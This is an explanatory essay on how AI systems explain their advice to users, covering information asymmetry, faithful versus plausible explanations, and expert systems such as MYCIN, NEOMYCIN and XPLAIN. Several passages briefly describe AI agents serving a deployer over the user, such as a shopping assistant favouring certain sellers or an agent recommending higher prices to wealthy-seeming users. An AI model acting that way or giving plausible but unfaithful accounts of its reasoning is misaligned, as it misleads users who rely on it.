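# Explanations from AI systems and the information gap between system and user

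## What users do not know about the systems that advise them

An explanation from an AI system tells a user how or why the system produced an output. Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that explain their advice, because users usually know less than a program's makers about how it produces its advice and how far they can depend on it. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, which exists whenever one party to a transaction or decision knows something relevant that the other does not.

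Suppose a hospital doctor would prescribe antibiotic B for a patient with a serious infection, but software the hospital bought from a company recommends antibiotic A. She has a few minutes to decide, and the software gives her only a drug name, a dose and perhaps some lines of explanation.

### Used cars, repairs and agents

The classic account of information asymmetry, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), is about used cars. People buy a new car without knowing whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), but after driving it for a while they have a fair idea. When they sell it, they know more about it than the buyer does. Since buyers can't tell good cars from lemons, both sell for the same price, so owners of good cars have a reason to keep them.

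Akerlof's numerical example shows the extreme case of this. Suppose cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, with values spread evenly, and each is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. Every sale could then benefit both sides. But suppose only the owners know how much their cars are worth. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, which is always less than p, so no car sells.

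Ignorance alone does not stop trade. Akerlof also worked out the case in which buyers and sellers are equally unsure about each car, and there trade goes ahead. He listed remedies for the unequal case, such as guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, which work without explaining anything to the buyer. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a licence certifies a level of skill. There are therefore alternatives to explanation that require much less of the user.

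A used car shows its quality after some months on the road. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an experience good, which they can judge once they have drunk it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a car that needs only an adjustment but gets a new engine. The car runs, and the customer cannot tell that he bought too much. An expert can also do too little, or do the cheap job and charge for the expensive one. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than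 a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. This difference would be expected if knowledge protects patients, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in other ways.

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, argue that advice from an algorithm is often a credence good, because people can use an algorithm repeatedly without learning how good it is. If the doctor gives antibiotic A and the patient recovers, for example, she never finds out whether he would also have recovered on B. The hospital could learn more by comparing hundreds of patients, which she can't do from a single case.

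The software also does part of a job on her behalf, and economists have a separate theory for such relationships. *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) defines an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the resulting problems into hidden action and hidden information. Under hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, as when a patient can't check how diligent the physician is. Under hidden information, the principal may see the action but not the observation the agent based it on, and so cannot tell whether the action was the most suitable one. The principal can't settle either question from the results, because luck affects them too. Arrow calls physician and patient a "notorious case", since the patient goes to the physician for knowledge he lacks. The doctor in the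 example is therefore her patient's agent and something like a principal to the software.

It is not obvious that software has goals of its own, so principal-agent theory may fit AI systems only loosely. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), which applies the theory to personal AI agents that recommend purchases, looks only at inputs and outputs and so does not need to assume that the agent intends anything. It defines "adversarial delegation" as a statistical pattern in which the expected price of the agent's recommendations is higher when the user's data suggest wealth than when they do not, even though the user never asked for that. Conflicting goals alone are not enough to cause trouble. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) sets out the standard result that, if both sides had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract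 that kept even an agent with different goals in line.

### Four things the doctor might want to know

What the doctor lacks is not one piece of information. She could ask:

- How does the system work in general? She may not know what data it takes in, or whether its makers built it with patients like hers in mind. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, expects people who take up an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for a user) to know little beforehand about its abilities and limits, above all in a new setting.
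- Why did it give this output? She wants to know what it was about this patient that led to A and not B.
- How likely is it to be right in this case? The company may publish that the software is right 90% of the time. That is disclosure, meaning information about a system's general quality and not about one output. It is an average, and her patient may be of a kind on which the software does badly.
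- Whose interests does it serve? The company may have a deal with the maker of antibiotic A, or the hospital may have set the software to favour cheap drugs. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that runs on instructions to prefer certain sellers, even where a lower price is available. Such an assistant works partly for the company that deployed it.

An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The doctor may know from hospital records that the software is usually right but not know how it works. Even a perfect account of how it weighed the blood tests would not reveal that somebody had removed the best drug from the list of options beforehand.

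### The system, its provider and the user

Some of the information the doctor lacks is in the computation that led the system to antibiotic A. The provider, the company that built or sells the software, has other information the doctor lacks, because it has seen the test results and complaints and knows what deals it has signed. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experimental market of good and bad AI systems. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, they point out that providers have an incentive to publish favourable facts and hide unfavourable ones, or to make a product needlessly complex so that its weak points are hard to find.

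The two gaps call for different remedies. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the research agency of the US Defense Department, adopts the computer scientist Ed Felten's distinction between algorithms that are confidential and those too complex for a layperson to follow. A court can order a company to reveal a trade secret, but that would not make a complicated model easier to follow.

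How much the provider itself knows depends on the kind of system. An expert system reasons with knowledge that people have written down, usually as if-then rules from human experts. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on infections, is the best-known example. If the doctor's software were of this kind, it could display the rules behind its choice of antibiotic A (a rule trace), and its makers could read the same rules. The doctor's problem would mostly be getting to see the rules and understanding them without further explanation.

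A learned model gets its behaviour from fitting parameters to data, such as the records of past patients, and nobody writes its rules. Mueller and colleagues observe that managers can understand a simple learned model such as logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability, well enough to defend its results to shareholders and regulators, but that they can no longer do so with deep neural networks. The language models behind today's chatbots are deep neural networks. A model is opaque if a person cannot follow its workings even with full access, or is not allowed to see them. When complexity is the cause, the provider shares much of the user's ignorance, and an explanation usually has to be post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model has given its output.

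The comparison with used cars is imperfect. The seller of a lemon knows that it is a lemon, but no one, including the model, necessarily knows the causes of a model's output in that sense, even though those causes are in the model. Biermann and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm's developer can judge the quality of its advice, and Kolt calls it an open scientific question what "knowledge" an AI agent retains and whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

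The user may also know things that the system does not. Ross allowed in 1973 that either the agent or the principal may have the better information. The doctor has examined the patient, and she may know that he stopped taking antibiotic A last year because it made him sick, and that nobody entered this in his record. To use that fact, she needs to find out only whether the software took it into account, not everything the software contains. She could learn that from an explanation of this one output.

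### Faithful and plausible, trust and reliance

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for conflating two properties of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and plausible if it seems convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a model recommends a drug and the screen lists poor kidney function as the reason. The explanation is faithful if the kidney test did drive the choice. It is plausible if the doctor finds it convincing, even if the model based its choice on which ward the patient was on.

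A user cannot tell by careful reading whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning or only plausible. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies, and would rather measure how faithful it is. Plausibility varies with the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Researchers still distinguish faithfulness from plausibility when they study language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes testing faithfulness as an open problem.

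Trust and reliance are also easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that a system will serve them well when they cannot be certain, while reliance is the act of using what the system provides. The doctor expresses trust when she tells a colleague that the software is excellent, and she relies on it when she prescribes A because the software recommended it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) holds that trust guides reliance where a complete understanding of the machine is impractical, as it is for her. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as a doctor alone on a night shift might.

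Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. If the system recommends drug A to a doctor who had chosen B, the doctor switches if A is better and otherwise stays with B. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A user who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system will do well on average, but Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance, because the user is only complying without distinguishing good advice from bad.

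### When an explanation closes the gap

An explanation closes the information gap between the doctor and the software if it accurately describes the software, tells her something new that she understands, and leads her to a better decision than the recommendation alone would have. The comparison is with the recommendation alone because good advice can improve her decision without an explanation.

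An explanation can be true and still tell the user nothing new. Suppose the screen correctly shows that the software chose A because of the kidney test. The doctor ordered that test this morning for this purpose and assumed the software would use it. A printout of the model's entire calculation would be more complete and contain much she didn't know, but she couldn't use any of it.

An explanation can be true and tell the user something new, yet still lead to a worse decision. Suppose a clinician plans to prescribe drug B, but the software recommends drug A because of an old laboratory result she overlooked. The explanation reports this accurately and clearly, so she switches to A. But B was the right choice, because A is dangerous in combination with another drug the patient takes, which the software has no record of.

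Jacovi and Goldberg invented an opposite case, an imaginary system that highlights the parts of a text that supposedly led to its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. If the doctor used this system on her patient's notes, she would follow its advice when "fever" was highlighted and hesitate when a comma was. Her decisions would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the software reached its output. The highlighting is presented as the reason the software chose the drug, but it actually gives her a hint about how likely the software is to be right. A plain confidence score could give her the same information without the false explanation.

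An explanation's truth matters even if the explanation improves a user's decisions. The improvement lasts only as long as convincing explanations happen to accompany right answers, and nothing on the screen would warn her when that stopped. The explanation may also matter in its own right. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that he takes to be the model's actual reasoning. Because the explanation has legal consequences, they think one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

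Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also want people to treat what a language model writes about its own decisions as arguments to weigh, not as an account of how the model reasoned. These positions are in tension, but the second has some merit. If the software lists the clinical evidence for and against antibiotic A, the doctor can check each item against her patient, and how the model produced the list hardly matters. Such a list is medical advice and may well help her more than a true account of the computation would, but she learns nothing about the software from it.

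## Expert systems that showed their rules, 1973 to 1990

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging aid. While building the program at Stanford in the early 1970s, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, which displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question. The rule appeared in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in, so the command was of little use to anyone but the developers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a later book about the project, recounts how the team realised at its weekly meetings that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. The rules were displayed in English by the time the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973.

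In the same year Gorry, a researcher at MIT, published an essay that impressed the Stanford team. His group had a program that made good decisions about kidney failure, but he thought experts could use and improve such a program directly only if it gave its reasons in terms a physician would understand. Displaying a single rule did not meet that standard. Over the next two years Randall Davis turned RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW, that let a doctor follow a whole chain of reasoning.

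### How MYCIN put its rules into English

MYCIN could translate its rules into English because they were all built from the same small set of parts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues count 60 of these "primitives" in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. One tests whether an organism has a certain property, and another draws a conclusion. Each primitive has an English template with blanks, which the program filled in with the rule's terms. Rule 009 read roughly: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and its shape is a coccus (round), there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Nobody had to write a separate explanation for each rule, and MYCIN could display a new rule as soon as an expert added it, as long as the rule used the standard parts.

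The alternative was canned text, sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of a program. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, warns that someone can change the code and forget the text, so that the program describes something it no longer does. MYCIN's rule displays could not go out of date in this way, and were faithful to that extent, because the conclusion and the English both came from the same rule. But Scott and colleagues wrote their own knowledge of the rule interpreter, the part that decides which rule to try next, into the explanation routines by hand instead of having MYCIN read the interpreter's code. A change to the interpreter could therefore have made those routines wrong.

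MYCIN reasoned backwards from goals. To find the identity of an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about identity. If a rule's conditions mentioned a fact that the program did not have yet, finding that fact became a new goal, which it pursued with further rules or by asking the doctor. It kept a record of all this, the history tree. Each node of the tree stands for a goal and lists the question MYCIN asked and the rules it tried, with a note of whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When a rule gave rise to a new goal, the node for that goal hangs below the node that contains the rule. Scott and colleagues print this fragment:

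- Goal: identity of the organism. Question 7. Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded.
  - Goal: gram stain. Question 11. No rules.
  - Goal: category of the organism. Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Goal: did the patient catch the infection in hospital? Question 15. No rules.

The printed tree shows Rule 009 failing at its first condition, the gram stain. That looks like a mistake, because the organism in the accompanying consultation is gram-negative and so meets that condition. It fails the second condition, a round shape, because it is rod-shaped.

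### Asking WHY twice, then HOW

The published consultation begins at question 15, the lowest node in the tree, which is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN first restates her question in full to show how it has interpreted the word. It then goes up one node, to the organism's category, and prints Rule 037, which connects the two nodes. Three of the rule's conditions are listed as established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The condition still open is that the patient caught the infection outside the hospital. If that is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weakly suggestive evidence (.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

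She types WHY again, which now means "why does the category matter?" MYCIN draws its answer from the top node, identity, and from Rule 003. It has already established one of the rule's conditions, that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also has the same need for air as a member of the category, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that it is that member.

HOW leads down the tree instead of up. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, the program goes to the node for that goal, which the printed fragment omits. It cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. When she then asks about the gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so," because that node contains only question 11 and no rules.

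The numbers in these answers are certainty factors. A rule's certainty factor is how strongly to believe its conclusion if its conditions definitely hold. In *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), with 0 meaning no leaning either way. When several rules supported one conclusion, MYCIN combined their factors. In one case, the combined factor for *E. coli* rose from .47 to .55 to .74 as three rules contributed.

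Certainty factors are not probabilities, although they look like them. In another printed answer, MYCIN gives *E. coli* .74 and *Bacteroides* .7 as identities of the same organism. These add up to 1.44, whereas probabilities could total at most 1. Clancey writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the factors in many rules reflect both likelihood and how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who sees .4 next to a dangerous bacterium therefore can't tell how much of the number reflects likelihood and how much reflects danger.

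After the consultation, the doctor could also type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN recognised them fairly crudely, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, and she had to name the organism each time because the program did not keep track of the conversation. But it could explain why it had not reached some other conclusion, which matters a good deal to a doctor who disagrees. If she asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it looked for the rules that would have pointed to streptococcus and reported what had kept it from using them.

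An example in Clancey's paper shows how a trace could be useful. A doctor answers no to MYCIN's question about whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. From this the program infers with certainty that he is not immunosuppressed, and from that, also with certainty, that he has not received corticosteroids. Suppose he does take steroids and the doctor did not think of them when she answered. If she later asks for the basis of the steroid conclusion, MYCIN displays the rule and her answer to question 23. This explanation is true, and it shows her that the program inferred something false from her answer. She can then correct the error and make a better decision.

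A doctor using MYCIN had to ask the right questions to understand its reasoning. Wallis and Shortliffe say its answers accurately described part of that reasoning, but a user who wanted to understand all of it had to call up every rule involved. A doctor could type a number after WHY to get several steps in one answer, but users seldom did.

### What 146 physicians wanted

The MYCIN team had assumed that doctors would want explanations, and in 1980 Shortliffe and Randy Teach, an educational psychologist, set out to ask them. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports answers from 146 physicians, although another chapter of the same book gives the number as 200. Eighty-five of the 146 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and filled in the questionnaire before it started. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors nearby,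 none of whom had signed up for the course. Nearly half of all respondents had no experience with computers.

One part of the questionnaire asked the physicians how far they agreed, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do. They agreed most strongly that programs should be able to explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions (average 1.42), and next that programs should be portable and flexible enough to use anywhere at any time (1.14). On average, they slightly disagreed that a program should never make an error in treatment planning (−0.25) and that it should never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45). Their opinions varied more on errors than on explanations, with standard deviations of about 1.3 and 0.8.

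Nobody asked these doctors to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself, so their answers don't show that they cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Both statements about errors contain the word "never", and a doctor can reject that standard and still expect a program to be right nearly all the time. Teach and Shortliffe drew the more modest conclusion that physicians will accept a program that performs as well as a human expert if it can also explain its advice.

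More than half the sample had chosen to attend a course on medical computing, and everyone in it either came from the area around Stanford or was interested enough to travel there. Teach and Shortliffe concede that they cannot be certain their results apply to doctors across the country, but on the next page they see no reason why a national survey would give very different results. Their caution seems better founded. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course, and their average demands rose from .44 to .72 while the order of the items stayed the same. Knowing more about the programs therefore did not make explanation seem less important to them. The questionnaire measured only what people wanted. Finding out whether explanations helped would have required giving users different kinds and comparing the effects, as later experiments did with traces,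 justifications and accounts of strategy.

### What a student could not learn from the rules

The weakness of rule traces became obvious in teaching, because students lack much of the medical knowledge behind MYCIN's rules. A doctor in a consultation already has that knowledge and needs only a reminder. Clancey (1979) built GUIDON, a program that discussed patient cases with medical students and took its subject matter from MYCIN's rules. The rules came from experts and MYCIN could already print them in English, yet Clancey recalls his surprise at how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student. He analyzed the rules closely but did not measure what students learned, so his conclusion depends on his examples.

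The simplest of them is the tetracycline rule: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. MYCIN could display this rule and apply it correctly, but the program did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey calls such reasons *support*. They matter for decisions as well as for learning, because someone who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If an infection threatens a child's life, for example, a doctor may have to prescribe tetracycline even though it will stain the child's teeth.

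It is hard to decide how much support to give. One could also explain how the drug binds to bone, and then the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already accept, which is why people don't ask what is wrong with black teeth. The explanation need not be true. For example, teachers long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

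The steroids rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It concludes that the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1). The reason is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. The rule leaves out this reason and other information as well.

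A student also needs what Clancey calls *structure*, the classifications behind the rules, to see how the rule fits in with others. Steroids are one of several things that can weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's rules did not express any of these connections, and its knowledge base did not even contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A rule about protein in the spinal fluid shows what students lost as a result. It lists five ranges of values with several certainty factors for each, and looks formidable on the screen. The expert reduced the principle to one sentence, saying that low protein makes him think of a virus and high protein makes him think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis.

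*Strategy* is the plan for what to investigate first. In the steroids rule, it appears only in the order of the conditions. MYCIN checked them from first to last, so it settled whether the patient had meningitis, then whether the meningitis was bacterial, and only then considered steroids. This order sensibly goes from the general to the specific, but the display didn't show that it was a plan. All four conditions looked alike, although the first three only determine when to use the rule and the fourth is the medical evidence. A similar rule about alcoholism requires the patient to be over 17. A student might take this for a medical fact about age and meningitis, but its purpose was to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic.

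The order of conditions had a purpose that MYCIN could not explain, but the order of the rules often had no purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended only on when somebody had entered the rules. Alcohol came up before steroids because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroids rule is number 543. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls the order "completely arbitrary". In one consultation the questions run from neurosurgery to crowded housing, alcohol, hospital infection, inflammation of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. A student could not learn how an expert approaches meningitis from this sequence, because there was no plan behind it. The WHY command explained what a question was for, but not why it came at that point.

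Clancey considered rewriting the rules to reason through the causes of disease step by step, but decided against it. A doctor usually can't confirm the steps by which bacteria reached the brain, and can only assume that they happened. Experts go straight from the findings to the likely organisms, and use causal arguments afterwards to check that everything fits. Many physicians could not explain the rules they followed, or came up with reasons so slowly that they had clearly not been using those reasons. So the reasoning that solves a case efficiently may not explain it well. To deal with this, researchers in the 1980s changed how the system reasoned, recorded why its makers had built it as they did, or composed the explanation separately.

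### NEOMYCIN and explicit strategy

Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* reorganised MYCIN's knowledge to separate the strategy of diagnosis from the medical facts. It expressed the strategy as meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules.

MYCIN also allowed meta-rules, but they mixed general principles with medical facts. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule made the program try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. It was based on the principle of considering common causes first and the fact that Enterobacteriaceae are the more common cause of pelvic infections. The rule stated neither, so a student who saw it would have learned only an isolated instruction. In NEOMYCIN, the principle is a meta-rule that applies to any disease, and a classification of diseases records which causes are common and which are unusual.

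Suppose NEOMYCIN is considering bacterial meningitis and has dealt with the common causes. A meta-rule then directs it to pursue any unusual causes. It finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria* in its classification and takes them in turn. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for gram-negative rods, but the program first asks whether the patient's defences are weak in general, as a physician would. The same question about J. Smith had seemed odd in MYCIN's trace, where it served to rule out steroids, but NEOMYCIN can display its reason for asking.

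In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels used this design to explain the program's strategy. An explanation could be concrete, referring to the current patient, or abstract, giving a general principle that a student could apply to other patients. Like MYCIN's rule displays, these explanations were faithful because they described the rules that controlled the program, in this case meta-rules.

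To achieve this clarity, Clancey spent many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to find out what they had meant. Some arbitrary choices remained after the reorganisation. The meta-rules that choose the next question rely on different links between findings and diseases, and Clancey admits ordering them arbitrarily because he had no theory of which links should come first. A program that can explain its strategy may still be unable to give the medical reasons for its rules. Clancey compared several expert systems of the time and found that none represented its support knowledge.

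### XPLAIN and the record of how a program came about

Swartout wanted to supply those reasons. He worked at MIT on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained, as the program could not have, that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

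The program could translate its own code into English. To explain how it had checked a patient's thyroid function, it reported that it had added myxedema (a thyroid disease) to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and the program never stated plainly that it was going to lower the dose. The translation was accurate, but the code had never contained the medical reasons. The programmers needed those reasons to write the program, but the program could run without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

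Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, therefore had another program write the advisor and record how it did so. The program used two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contained facts about causes. For example, low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The *domain principles* contained methods. One was to check for any finding that makes a drug's harmful effects worse, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it.

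The writer began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it down into narrower goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. It searched the principles for a method for this goal, found the one about harmful effects, and then searched the model for findings that fit the method. Potassium and calcium both fit, so it created a step for each. It continued until only simple operations such as arithmetic were left, and these made up the finished advisor. The record of the process is a tree, the *refinement structure*, with the most general goal at the top.

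When the advisor asks for a patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and the principle that produced it. It explains that the system is anticipating toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis can each disturb the heartbeat in the same way, and so it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks "why?" about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the analogy with potassium. The old advisor answered the calcium question by listing its goals: it was beginning therapy, which involved checking sensitivities, which involved checking calcium.

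Having to give reasons also exposed a medical error. The old advisor treated myxedema, like low potassium, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and its explanation accurately described this mistaken method. But the principle for anticipating toxicity required the effects of a finding and the drug to add up, and myxedema did not meet this requirement. Swartout went back to the medical literature and discovered that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The disease does not make the heart more sensitive to the drug.

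XPLAIN's explanations are true in a slightly different sense from MYCIN's. They report why the advisor contains a step. When the advisor calculates a patient's dose, it compares a measurement with a threshold and multiplies the dose by a constant, without reasoning about the heartbeat. A doctor can learn from the record why the step is there, but to check the calculation she needs a description of the code, which XPLAIN could also produce.

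Swartout rebuilt only major portions of the Digitalis Advisor. As evidence, he compared the old and new explanations side by side, but he did not test whether doctors chose better doses. He also noticed gaps in what XPLAIN could explain. If its advice meant waking a patient at two in the morning for a dose, the doctor would want to know that a few hours make little difference, but XPLAIN could not explain this. Teachers also sometimes tell what Swartout called "white lies", simplified accounts that are strictly wrong, and correct them once the student has understood. XPLAIN could leave things out but did not deliberately distort them. Swartout suggested that it might keep older, simpler versions of the advisor and explain those first.

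### Explanations composed apart from the reasoning

Wallis and Shortliffe used a milder way to make explanations easier to follow. Their prototype shortened the chain of reasoning to suit the user. Each concept had a complexity rating, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. For a user at level 3, the explanation of how an overactive parathyroid gland leads to kidney stones included only one intermediate step, high calcium. If the user asked for more detail, the prototype added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. The shortened explanations were incomplete, but every step in them came from the system's own reasoning.

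Clancey instead tried adding material, with a program that restated 40 of MYCIN's rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. This is the reason behind the rule, and knowing it would help a student remember the rule. But MYCIN had inferred the organisms directly from alcoholism, with no step involving the lungs.

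Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, turned this separation into a method. They thought existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it, because those explanations were little more than traces of the detailed steps. In their view, a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They treated producing an explanation as a complex problem in its own right and gave it to a separate process, which draws on the system's line of reasoning and on further knowledge of the subject.

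In the case of J. Smith, a reconstructed account is clearer than MYCIN's trace. The trace goes from weak defences to immunosuppression to steroids to a list of bacteria, in an order that depends on which questions the program was designed to avoid asking. A reconstructed account of the steroids rule could begin with the patient: he takes steroids, steroids weaken the immune system, bacteria that live in the body can therefore cause meningitis, and *E. coli* is one of them. A colleague would explain it the same way, and a doctor can check each step against what she knows without learning how the program manages its goals.

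A separate explainer cannot guarantee that its explanation describes the system. The old Digitalis Advisor lowered the dose for myxedema on the mistaken assumption that the disease makes the heart more sensitive. A separate explainer with a good medical textbook would have found a sound reason for the lower dose, which is that myxedema slows the removal of the drug. The explanation would have been medically correct and convincing, and the doctor would have had no reason to suspect that the program had used a different method. More knowledge makes an explainer better at justifying conclusions that the system reached for bad reasons. Wick and Thompson's explainer started from the system's line of reasoning, which limits how far an explanation can stray, but it could depart from that line wherever another was clearer.

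The reconstruction does little harm if a doctor only wants arguments to weigh. But if she wants to know whether to rely on the program for the next patient, it might hide the kind of flaw she is looking for, such as the false inference that J. Smith had not received steroids.

In *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990), Tong noted that almost all commercial expert system shells, the ready-made packages for building such programs, had adopted trace explanations like MYCIN's. Most users therefore had no choice about the kind of explanation they got. Most shells described the rules with canned text. By then, some experts were arguing that the knowledge used to explain a system should be completely separate from the knowledge it reasons with. This meant collecting and maintaining a second body of knowledge, whereas a trace took little extra work once the rules were written.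 Researchers who later devised post hoc explanations for learned models had no such trace to use.

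## The first experiments on users, 1990 to 2007

By 1990 the builders of expert systems had argued for more than fifteen years about what makes a good explanation, but had hardly ever tested one on users. Researchers in information systems, a field that studies how people and organisations use computers, then began to run experiments. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) noted that people had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN, although no theory justified their use. They suggested looking for effects in how people use explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the system and how they decide. Theory is still a weak point thirty years later. In *Theorizing Explanations*, Herz and Klesel (2026) reviewed 44 information systems studies of explainable AI and found that most of the theories in them came from psychology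 and that other fields were largely unexplored.

Most of the early experiments measured users' perceptions of a system or their acceptance of its advice. This made sense at the time, because people seemed to reject a lot of good advice, and if a system's advice is better than the user's own judgement, anything that gets her to accept it is an improvement. *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) summarises the evidence on decision support systems, programs that use a model to advise on business decisions. It reports that many companies forecast their sales by managers' judgement alone, despite the excellent software available, and that those that use software often adjust its forecasts and make them worse. In laboratory experiments, students trained in computing ignored good advice even when they were paid for performance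 and could see that the program was outperforming them.

### Justifications convinced auditors most

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. They saw three types of explanation: a trace of the steps (as in MYCIN), a justification of why the steps are sound, and an account of the overall strategy (as in NEOMYCIN). The auditors found the advice more acceptable when it was explained, and justifications changed their beliefs the most.

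Ye and Johnson based the comparison on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In this model, someone who makes a *claim* must first give *data*, the facts that support it. A listener may accept the facts and still ask how they lead to the claim. More facts won't answer that question, so the speaker needs a *warrant*, a general statement that justifies the step from data to claim. The warrant should have *backing*, the body of knowledge that makes it credible. A *qualifier* expresses how strongly the claim holds, and a *rebuttal* names circumstances in which it fails.

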